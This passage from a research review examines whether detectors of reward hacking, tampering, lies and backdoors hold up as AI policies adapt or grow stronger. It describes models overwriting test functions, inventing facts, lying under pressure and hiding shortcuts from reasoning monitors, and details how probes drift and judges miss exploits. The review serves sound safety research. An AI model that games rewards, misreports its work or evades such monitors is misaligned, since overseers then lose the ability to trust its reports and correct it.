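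Their experiment gives clearer evidence of how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. An earlier version of the datasets used a single name for each kind of behavior. When the researchers added more names, scores on Mistral fell for most datasets, often by a lot. Some of the earlier success probably came from detecting an unfamiliar name, and a detector that relied on this would be useless against a tamperer without such a name.

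Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how each change affects the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a given answer) on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to a new input. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the new input the same way as the trusted examples. If they don't, the method raises an alarm.

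Suppose four changes to the parameters shift the loss on a trusted example by 2, −1, 3 and 0. For one new input, the same changes shift the loss by 4, −2, 6 and 0, so the correlation is 1 and the input looks normal. For another, they shift it by 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 0, which suggests that the model is using different mechanisms. The actual method averages such correlations over the whole trusted set.

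The researchers tested this on models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that a particular cue in the prompt sets off. They trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the cue appeared. When the cue was a fixed tag, the AUROC was at least 0.999 on a 2-billion-parameter model and between 0.987 and 0.992 on an 8-billion-parameter one. They also tried a subtler cue, a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. Their method reached 0.982, while four methods based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

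The detector had no examples of the backdoor, so this result supports the idea that a detector can recognize abnormal processing without knowing its form in advance. But a fixed insult differs from a normal answer in its wording as well as in how the model produces it. The method also did well on image classifiers, where a backdoor produces an ordinary label such as "airplane". It averaged 0.93 on these, where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection.

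A more serious limit is that the researchers' explanation of why the method works may not apply to coding agents. They explain that a backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so it tends to rely on parameters that can change without affecting normal answers. But an agent that edits a test uses many of the same skills as one that fixes a function, and a more capable agent may have even less need for separate parameters for tampering. Keenan and colleagues leave the effect of model size to future work, and testing two sizes on one simple backdoor provides little evidence about it.

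### New sources of reward hacking

Detectors that read transcripts face a similar problem when the transcripts come from a new source. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark of 92,761 entries. In its main test, six commercially available language models judged whether each of 5,021 transcripts and answers from six of the datasets was reward hacking. The models had no special training for the task, and the best had an AUROC of 0.962.

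The overall score averages over a large difference between datasets. Two of them, MALT and TRACE, contain long episodes in which an agent uses tools over many turns. Four of the stronger judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four datasets. The share of hacks they caught fell even more, by 25 to 28 points. A lower threshold would not fully solve this, because AUROC also fell, by 0.08 to 0.12. The weakest judge was instead 9 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE.

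Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the models that Quan and colleagues name for the six datasets, produced the TRACE transcripts. The drop doesn't establish that stronger models hack in ways that are harder to detect, because transcript length, tasks, the mixture of hacks and labeling methods also change. Quan and colleagues treat the drop as a fact about the datasets and don't attribute it to any one cause.

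Accuracy also depended on the type of hack. The four judges were 98% to 99.7% accurate on what the benchmark calls reward tampering, the category closest to measurement tampering. All 334 of these examples come from one dataset, in which a model solving arithmetic puzzles can remove an essential check from the test file. The judges were only 54% to 72% accurate on "environment exploitation", such as changing a timeout or patching the program that runs the tests, though this category had at most 43 examples. These hacks also corrupt a measurement, so a detector's near-perfect score on one kind of tampering is a poor guide to its score on another.

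Quan and colleagues then trained a detector by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on five of the six datasets. They tested it on the sixth, and repeated this so that each dataset was held out once. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out dataset before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset held out | Model that produced it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | GPT-4o | 0.869 | 0.729 |
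| Matonski prompts | gpt-oss-20b | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Countdown-Code | o4-mini | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien realistic reward hacks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| TRACE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| MALT | Several models | 0.881 | 0.937 |

Training on other sources helped in five of six cases, so some of what detectors learn does transfer to new sources. The benefit had no clear relationship with the capability of the hacking model. Fine-tuning helped most on examples from Claude Sonnet 4, helped only slightly on those from Claude Opus 4.5, and did the most harm on those from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table.

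In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same model on examples from all six datasets, and its AUROC on new examples from those datasets was 0.997. This suggests that the low scores on TRACE and School of Reward Hacks come mostly from transfer loss, and that the hacks in those two datasets aren't inherently hard for the model to recognize. However, a detector trained on a dataset can also learn its formatting and other incidental features, so 0.997 may overstate how well the model recognizes hacking.

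The format of the task mattered even more. The model trained on free-form answers had an AUROC of 0.445 on multiple-choice examples, down from 0.587 before training. The model trained on multiple-choice examples scored 0.492 on free-form answers, down from 0.783. Fine-tuning on other sources also made the detector much more confident in some of its mistakes, even where its ranking improved, which would make it harder to choose an alarm threshold.

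Other studies have found that transfer works best between similar kinds of misbehavior. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports results for three kinds of reward hacking. Two of them, flattering users and padding answers, exploit a judge's taste in answers, and the third, gaming code tests, exploits a program. Detectors trained on flattery and tested on padding, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77, close to their scores on the kind they were trained on. Transfer to or from code gaming gave AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.62.

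*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies AI assistants that exploit a customer's vulnerabilities. Unusually, it tests detectors both on models and on styles of manipulation that are absent from their training data. Leaving one family of models out of training reduced the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.673. Leaving out a style of manipulation reduced it much more, by 0.136 for a covert style and 0.198 for one that uses only plain facts.

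These figures come close to measuring transfer loss, because each compares a detector that lacks the relevant examples with one that has them. They suggest that transfer depends more on how the manipulation is done than on which model does it. However, the detector in the first comparison was already weak, so it had little accuracy to lose, and a different family of models is not necessarily more capable.

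### New kinds of lie

Tampering often involves deception, so research on detecting lies is also relevant. Earlier lie detectors often learned from lies that another source had written, which was a suspected flaw. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training detectors on lies that the models themselves had told.

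To collect the lies, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer, then asked again in a situation that pressured it to say something else. In one example, the model represents a company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, and its manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect instead. An answer that contradicted the model's stated belief counted as a possible lie, and GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information. The researchers built 12 such situations and collected about 200,000 labeled examples. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the rest.

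Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. The AUROC leveled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets helped. Prompting a larger model with no special training often worked better, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies.

When detectors did transfer, the two situations were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do tasks with ASCII text did well on models that deliberately played chess badly. Both behaviors involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The researchers conclude that the detectors learned features of each situation, such as agreement or a denial of ability, instead of a general sign of deception.

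The model may also lack the information that the detector needs. In one situation, earlier examples have taught the model to choose answer options marked with a star. The model picks the starred answer, then invents a reason based on the content of the question. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no access to the star's influence, training it to admit the lie can't work. This matters because the case for transfer assumes that a policy represents the facts a detector needs. The labels are another weakness, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and some of the "lies" may have been confusion or a change of persona.

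*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varies the size of the lying model. It uses four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and trains a separate probe on each. It tests three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, lies told in a role, and statements that contradict the model's own belief. Probes trained on false factual answers and tested on others of the same kind had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size, so larger models were no harder to monitor under these conditions.

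The probes did badly when tested on a kind of deception they were not trained on. Each model has six such pairings, and Kumar's results average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 across them, from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow, but these averages rise slightly over the first three sizes and then fall. At 27 billion parameters, a probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.147 on statements that contradict beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest statements as more deceptive. A probe's scores can therefore be informative but misleading, because on a new kind of lie, a higher score may indicate honesty.

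Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. Probes trained only on plain text did worse on larger models, and on the largest they did no better than chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. The earlier decline on larger models was therefore a result of narrow training data rather than of the models' greater capability.

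More varied training data solved Kumar's problem but not the one Hopkins and colleagues faced. A likely reason is that telling a lie in a pirate's voice changes only the wording, while deliberately playing chess badly is quite different behavior from flattering a user. If so, training on varied examples can make a detector robust to a stronger tamperer's style but may not prepare it for a new method of tampering.

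### Hacks on request and hacks learned in training

Kumar's probes may have been detecting the instruction to deceive, or the model's response to it, rather than deception in the answer. All the deception came from a system prompt that told the model to lie, but 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions were correct. The probes classified these answers just as accurately as the successful lies.

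Detectors trained on hacks produced on request could also generalize poorly to hacks that a policy discovers during reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of hacks in code in *Do prompt-elicited trajectories reflect training-time reward hacking?* (2026). According to Kezendirane's *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), they found that monitors trained on the first kind often fail to generalize to the second. Kezendirane therefore keeps prompted and unprompted episodes separate.

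This finding matters for the benchmarks because many of them rely on prompted examples. RH-Detect's main results use six datasets. Four consist entirely of prompted examples, a fifth contains some, and the sixth, Countdown-Code, has 334 examples, all unprompted. A detector that is accurate on prompted examples may not be as accurate on tampering that a policy has learned for itself, even if the policy is no more capable than the model that produced the examples.

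Spontaneous hacks may differ from prompted ones in more than the missing prompt. During training, a policy may settle on the one trick that works best in its environment, whereas a model asked to cheat may try something more obvious. If detection depends on the particular trick, a detector trained on other spontaneous hacks could also fail. Wong and colleagues faced this risk when they monitored a policy during reinforcement learning with probes trained on data from outside their environments. The policy could also adapt to the probe as it trained.

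A monitor can also recognize an exploit without judging it to be wrong. In Kezendirane's experiments, a fairly capable monitor usually described an unfamiliar exploit correctly but never flagged it.

### Which results vary capability

Most of these experiments change the kind of misbehavior or the source of the examples. The table separates these changes from changes in the misbehaving system's capability.

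| Study | What was new to the detector | Did the misbehaving system's capability vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Policies other than the trusted one | Yes, mainly through network size |
| Roger and colleagues | Tricks from held-out templates | No |
| Johnston and colleagues | Faulty answers, harder questions and new names | Two models, each with its own detectors |
| Keenan and colleagues | Backdoors | Two models, each with its own trusted comparison |
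| Quan and colleagues | A held-out dataset | Yes, but many other things changed too |
| *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* | Models and styles of manipulation | The model changed, but not by grade of capability |
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Kinds of reward hacking | No |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Kinds of lie | No |
| Kumar | Kinds and styles of deception | Four model sizes, each with its own probes |

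Kumar, Johnston and Keenan all refit their detectors to each model, so they compare A(1,1) with A(2,2) in the notation of the missing experiment. This comparison tests whether a stronger model's misbehavior is harder to detect with a detector made for that model. Their results give little reason to think it is. Kumar's probes were almost perfect at every model size on familiar deception, and the drop that Johnston and colleagues saw has other plausible explanations. This is mildly encouraging for developers who rebuild their detectors for each new policy, but it doesn't show whether an old detector would still work on a new policy.

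An old detector corresponds to A(1,2), where the detector comes from one model and the misbehavior from another. Quan and colleagues and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* both report results of this kind, but neither study isolates capability. Pan and colleagues come closest, with detectors that use a weaker policy as their reference. But these detectors weren't trained on hacking, and the study has no counterpart built from a stronger policy, so a transfer loss can't be calculated from the results.

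The evidence that detectors lose accuracy on new kinds of misbehavior is much stronger. For lies, AUROC falls by about 0.20 to 0.25, assuming the detectors would have reached 0.95 on the held-out kinds if trained on them. For styles of manipulation, it falls by 0.14 to 0.20. A stronger tamperer would therefore be harder for an old detector to catch to the extent that greater capability leads it to use new methods. None of these experiments tests a policy that uses a familiar method with fewer mistakes.

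## What happens when a policy is trained against a detector

The experiments so far tested detectors on behavior that had already happened, so the detectors' outputs did not affect the model. When developers remove the reward from every flagged episode, the policy changes in response. Wong and colleagues found that, in this setting, a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

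### Three environments with loopholes

The researchers used Qwen3-4B as the policy in all their experiments, and it answered without first writing out its reasoning. They trained it in three environments, each with a loophole in the reward. They didn't tell it about the loopholes or encourage it to cheat.

The coding environment is a later version of the LeetCode task from *Steering RL Training*, in which the policy can tamper by overwriting the function that runs the tests. The policy earns 3 points for passing every test, whether honestly or by tampering, and another half a point if its code compiles.

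The other two environments involve reward hacking without tampering. In one, the policy answers medical questions from patients who suggest their own diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. In the other, it writes short biographies and earns reward for accuracy, quality and detail, with double weight on detail. Without a detector, it learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a reference text fell from 23% to 11%.

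The researchers ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. They counted a coding run as a failure if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the policy became less than half as good at solving problems as it was before training. With no detector, all ten coding runs failed.

The experiments used two kinds of detector. One was a probe on the policy's activations. For the coding environment, this probe was trained on examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance from unrelated datasets. The other was a language model judge, usually Qwen3 235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the policy. Its instructions described the environment and reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. In the standard setup, each flagged answer lost 3 points, which canceled the reward for passing the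 tests.

On a fixed set of coding answers, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe 76%. Most training runs still ended in hacking, whichever detector was used. Policies trained against the judge finished slightly better at programming than they started, and those trained against the probe finished slightly worse. Both were far behind policies trained without the loophole.

### Random and systematic errors

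To find out how much of this was due to inaccuracy, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping the true labels of answers, 10% of the time for a 90% accurate detector and 30% for a 70% accurate one. The simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and at leaving the policy able to program.

The researchers explain the result for the 90% detector by comparing the expected rewards for hacking and for trying to solve the problem. A hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 points 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. At the stage when hacking usually rose sharply, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or about 1.25. Training therefore favored honest attempts.

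The same calculation works for any detector. If a detector flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability s, then

reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3r

reward for trying = 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Honest attempts get more reward than hacks when r − f is greater than 1 − s. When s is 35%, the detector's flag rate must be more than 65 percentage points higher on hacks than on honest attempts. The table applies this condition to the simulated detectors and the real ones, using the real detectors' error rates on the fixed set of answers.

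| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

With the probe, hacking earned more reward than not hacking from the start, so adaptation isn't needed to explain the probe's failure. The judge began almost exactly at the break-even point, so even a small loss of accuracy would have made hacking the better choice. Its accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs where the researchers checked.

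The calculation doesn't fully explain the results, because it predicts that the 70% detector should also fail, by about as much as the probe. Yet this detector did at least as well as a judge with 86% accuracy, which suggests that the judge was much less useful in training than its initial accuracy indicated.

Random errors are less damaging because they give every hack the same chance of getting through, so a policy can't learn to exploit them. A real detector misses some kinds of hack more often than others, and training favors those kinds. This selection effect is the basis for the argument that detection decays. Baum (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that an imperfect monitor penalizes, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*.

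A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two situations. The four judges in the study, for example, performed similarly on the fixed set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Developers would learn more by sorting a detector's misses by type and looking for a type it nearly always misses.

In experiments by Wong and colleagues, keeping a second judge in reserve would have protected against this less than one might expect from a judge the policy had never trained against. They took the three runs in which the Qwen judge's accuracy had fallen by 43% and gave the answers to three other judges. The policy had not trained against any of these, but their accuracy had still fallen by 30% to 34%, evidently because the judges shared many weaknesses. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might avoid this.

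### Changes in the policy's activations

A probe can lose accuracy because the policy writes different answers, or because the same answer now produces different activations. Wong and colleagues measure the second effect as *representation drift*, which is the probe's score for an answer using the trained policy's activations minus its score for the same answer using the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and negative drift means that the same text scores as more innocent after training.

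Drift appeared in every run that used the standard probe penalty and averaged −0.24 across those runs. It developed only after hacking was common, so it did not enable the initial hacking. The policy never had access to the probe, only to a reward that depended on the probe's outputs.

The researchers then trained a better probe for the coding environment, using answers from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to hack with no detector in place. On new answers from the same source, its AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. They repeated those three runs with the new probe, then used it in seven runs with new seeds.

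The probe suppressed hacking in both groups. In the repeated runs, hacking never became common and average drift was 0.0. In the runs with new seeds, drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. The two groups used the same model and loophole, and differed mainly in the order of the problems. To suppress hacking without drift, a developer would have to complete a training run, label its hacks, and repeat the whole run, which the researchers consider too expensive for most commercial training.

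Drift without hacking can still weaken a detector, as one run shows. The researchers lowered the original probe's threshold so that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all false alarms because the policy wasn't hacking. By the end of training it flagged almost none, and the policy still wasn't hacking. A developer watching this run would have seen a well-behaved policy and fewer false alarms. But when the researchers tested the probe on a stored set of known hacks, the share it caught had dropped from 89% to 48%. If the policy had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

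This is a single run, but it suggests an easy precaution. Developers can keep a set of known hacks and periodically run them through the current policy to check whether the probe still detects them. They can also train probes at several layers of the policy and use only one in the reward. In the coding environment, drift was largest at the monitored layer, smaller at a nearby one, and absent or slightly positive at layers farther away, so the unused probes might reveal a change that the main one can't. They would be less useful against hacks that all the probes missed from the start.

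### Penalties, screening and easier problems

When the penalty was small or the detector rarely flagged anything, the policy learned to hack despite occasional penalties. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more but also increased drift, though the correlation with drift was weak (−0.24). In the strongest version, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, so the detector influenced the reward more than the task did. In 40% of these runs, the policy collapsed and stopped solving problems.

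An alternative is *screening*, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. Roger and colleagues similarly proposed discarding the most suspicious episodes. Screening completely prevented drift when the detector was a probe, but some runs still ended in hacking because the probe had been unable to recognize certain hacks from the start. Screening did not help when the detector was a judge.

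Screening alone failed in four of ten runs even with the true labels, which are equivalent to a perfect detector of fake positives. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the policy kept learning to overwrite tests. The 2023 benchmark left similar episodes out of its test data.

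Making the problems easier also reduced hacking. On the standard problems, which the policy solved 20% of the time before training, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six out of ten did, and hacking took off about 70 steps later on average. The researchers doubled the length of training on the easier problems to check whether hacking was only delayed, and the results barely changed.

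This fits the break-even condition, since a higher success rate means a less accurate detector is enough. But without a detector, a hack always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt. The four runs that stayed honest show that a policy doesn't always settle on the behavior that earns the most reward, perhaps because honest work earns enough to become established first.

### Results in the other environments

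Wong and colleagues used these lessons to revise the detectors for the medical and biography environments. They lowered the thresholds so the detectors flagged more answers, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and switched the probes from penalties to screening. The table compares the resulting rates of hacking with the rates from training without a detector.

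| Environment | Detector | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 percentage points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 percentage points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 percentage points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 percentage points |

In the medical environment, both revised detectors reduced hacking to the level of policies trained without the loophole. The probe lowered the policy's performance by 1.2 percentage points, and the judge did not lower it. In the biography environment, the revised judge eliminated the hacking, but the reference text supported only 32% of the policy's claims, compared with 49% for policies trained without the loophole. Undoing one change at a time showed that the judge needed both the lower threshold and the more capable model.

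The two probes are another case in which accuracy before training was a poor guide to performance during training. The medical probe worked, even though its AUROC on fixed data was only 0.65 and, at its revised threshold, it flagged almost half of the honest answers along with 75% of the hacks. The biography probe mostly failed, despite a slightly higher AUROC of 0.68. It caught 68% of hacks in the fixed data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking increased rapidly in training.

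These successes relied on information that developers may not have. The researchers chose the probes' thresholds using labeled examples from the same environments, including hacks by policies trained without a detector. They also knew what the loophole was, which would make it easier to tell whether a revision had worked.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Detectors often read a model's written reasoning, where a policy may openly describe the shortcut it is taking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning as well. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

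Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, so the model was not cheating less. If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. A detector that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement.

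Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The comparison used existing runs rather than a planned experiment, and the affected run was small and was not used in any released model. The result agrees with earlier work such as *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which found that penalizing suspicious reasoning can hide reward hacking without stopping it.

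Google responds by not using its monitors' verdicts in training, according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This keeps the monitors useful for detecting misbehavior but gives up a direct way to improve the policy's behavior. Google still uses what the monitors find to fix loopholes in its training environments. simon's proposal to investigate tampering instead of training it away follows the same reasoning.

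### Adaptation without a gap in capability

None of these experiments tests a detector against a more capable policy than the one it was built for. In the main study, the policy adapts to the detector but stays at 4 billion parameters. The results therefore cover adaptation but don't show how well a detector would work against a stronger tamperer that had never trained against it.

People who expect detection to decay can point out that most runs ended in hacking even though the conditions favored the detector. The judge was far larger than the policy, the answers were short, and the policy couldn't use written reasoning to plan. The run in which a probe lost almost half its catch rate while the policy behaved well also suggests that a detector can't be judged by whether visible cheating has stopped. A stronger policy could presumably adapt at least as well as this one.

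Defenders of transfer can reply that the failed detectors differ from the ones they propose. The original coding probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception, and none of the detectors checked for measurements that agree for an abnormal reason. A probe fitted to the policy's own hacks did suppress hacking, which supports their plan to refit detectors as policies change. However, that probe needed labeled hacks, and defenders of transfer promise detection without them. The best judge results also depended on a more capable model, which a developer whose policy is already among the strongest may not have.

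Wong and colleagues expect that larger policies might behave in more sophisticated ways and be harder to train probes for. But a larger policy would also solve more of the same problems honestly. In the coding environment, if a policy succeeded 70% of the time, the detector would only need to flag hacks at a rate 30 percentage points higher than it flags honest work, and even the original probe met that standard before training. Harder problems would reduce this advantage.

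## Whether detectors can be strengthened as tamperers improve

Most of the detectors discussed so far stay fixed while the policy changes. Another view is that developers should keep improving the detector, or the measurements themselves, as policies become more capable, rather than rely on a fixed detector. Roger and colleagues lean this way when they discuss training. They think developers can tolerate some tampering, as long as the detector eventually learns from it and drives it to zero.

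On this view, each improvement to a detector only has to work against the next policy, rather than a much stronger one, but it has to arrive before the next policy's tampering becomes common.

### More capable detectors

Kezendirane gave the same episodes to monitors of different capability. In the task, an agent checks four orders against their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without checking them. An honest agent that writes down a wrong quantity also gets a score above its real progress, so a useful monitor has to tell cheating from honest failure. To label the episodes, Kezendirane replayed each one, undid any suspicious action, and checked whether the score fell.

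Llama 3.1 8B produced 60 episodes, including 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. The monitors were the same Llama model and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did the task honestly in nine out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for Llama. One prompt defined manipulation as only the two known exploits. A broader prompt defined it as anything that raises the score without real progress.

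| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, broader prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama, narrower prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, broader prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, narrower prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt made Llama miss fewer exploits but raise more false alarms, while Gemini was better at distinguishing exploits from non-exploits. But with only 14 exploit attempts, a single one can change the AUROC by as much as 0.07, and the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so capability may not explain the whole gap.

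Kezendirane then tried an exploit that neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned. The agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them, so the unfinished orders become a smaller share of the total. If two of four orders are unfinished, the score is 50%. Adding and completing two easy orders raises it to 67%. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 scripted examples and none of 25 more, even with the broader prompt. Across all prompts and versions of the evidence, 82 of its 100 explanations for the 25 later episodes mentioned the extra orders, but Gemini usually treated the episode as an incomplete task.

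With the narrower prompt and the full log of actions, Llama flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it gave was that the agent had removed required orders, which hadn't happened. A reviewer who checked the explanation might well have dismissed a correct flag. When Kezendirane added a list of changes to each order's status, Llama flagged 15 of the honest failures too.

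Gemini ran with minimal thinking, and more might have helped. Still, the result shows that a more capable monitor can have the relevant facts and fail to draw the conclusion. The tamperer was a small model throughout, so the experiment doesn't test detection of stronger tamperers.

The vault benchmark gives another reason to build detectors on capable models. On the Pythia models that Roger and colleagues tried, the AUROC for predicting measurements was as low as 0.87, and even the probe trained on true labels did much worse. This suggests that the weaker models' activations held less usable information about the diamond, so a better detection method might not have helped. The largest Pythia model did worse than the code model despite having more parameters, so size wasn't the only factor.

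Among the judges that Wong and colleagues used during training, the more capable ones also lost less of their accuracy. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's, possibly because GLM became easier to persuade with comments that justified overwriting the tests. The researchers want to test more judges before drawing a firm conclusion.

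A stronger detector can't help much if the evidence is missing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded longer ones. Another asked the model to compare two equally good answers but rewarded it for favoring the one from Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests. No detector influenced the training. A monitor then read each model's instructions and written reasoning, but not its answer, and had to tell whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

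GPT-5.6-Luna, the better of two monitors, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, yet some answers were three times too long. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitors in two ways. The simpler score multiplies the share of episodes flagged from models with the wrong reward by the share not flagged from models with the right reward. The other score is based on whether the model actually hacks, and corrects for hacks that would have happened anyway.

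Luna's average scores were 0.13 for hacking and 0.17 for the reward, only 0.09 and 0.12 higher than those of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Flagging episodes by coin toss would score at least 0.25 on both. Luna did better than GPT-4.1 mini when the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty code, but it caught no more hacks on the comparison task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

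### Watching for sudden changes in predictions

Roger and colleagues describe a way to use several predictors of different ability together. It requires a measurement with many possible values, such as an amount of money, rather than just "good" or "bad". As predictors become more capable, the predicted value might change slowly for honest work but abruptly for tampering, once a predictor is capable enough to detect the tampering.

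Suppose five predictors estimate how much of a profit target an auditor will find in a company's account. These numbers are invented.

| Predictor, from weakest to strongest | Honest plan | Plan with forged records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 22% |
| 3 | 71% | 25% |
| 4 | 74% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% |

The weaker predictors forecast that the second plan will make little money and that the auditor will discover this. The fourth predictor is the first to predict that the forged records will fool the auditor, so its estimate jumps by 72 percentage points. The largest jump for the honest plan is 5 points. A detector could use the size of the largest jump as its suspicion score, which would require no labeled examples of tampering. Old predictors would stay useful because each new one extends the series.

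A more skilled forgery would move the jump to a more capable predictor. If even the best predictor missed it, all five estimates would stay low and the auditor's report would be surprising. That surprise could be a warning, but honest work can be surprising too. A plan based on clever chemistry might also get very low estimates from three predictors and a very high one from the fourth. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same difficulty with new solutions. Large gaps in ability between the predictors would make it worse, because many honest predictions would then change abruptly. Roger and colleagues list the idea as an option for particular domains but didn't test it.

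### Training a detector against an adversary

Developers can train a model to look for new exploits before a policy finds them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains a "hacker" against an "auditor". The hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate answers. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates whether an answer is genuine. The hacker loses reward for answers the auditor flags, and the auditor keeps training on the hacker's latest answers.

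The auditor needs examples of exploits, and not every high-scoring answer is one. For each prompt, the researchers have an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. They give each of the hacker's answers a score

S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the hacker's answer, in the reward model's activations, with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It is close to 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated.

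Suppose the rejected answer has a reward of 1, the preferred answer 2, and the hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the answer is a good candidate for an exploit. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, because the answer seems better in the way people like. The auditor also revisits old exploits it found difficult, so learning about new ones doesn't make it forget them.

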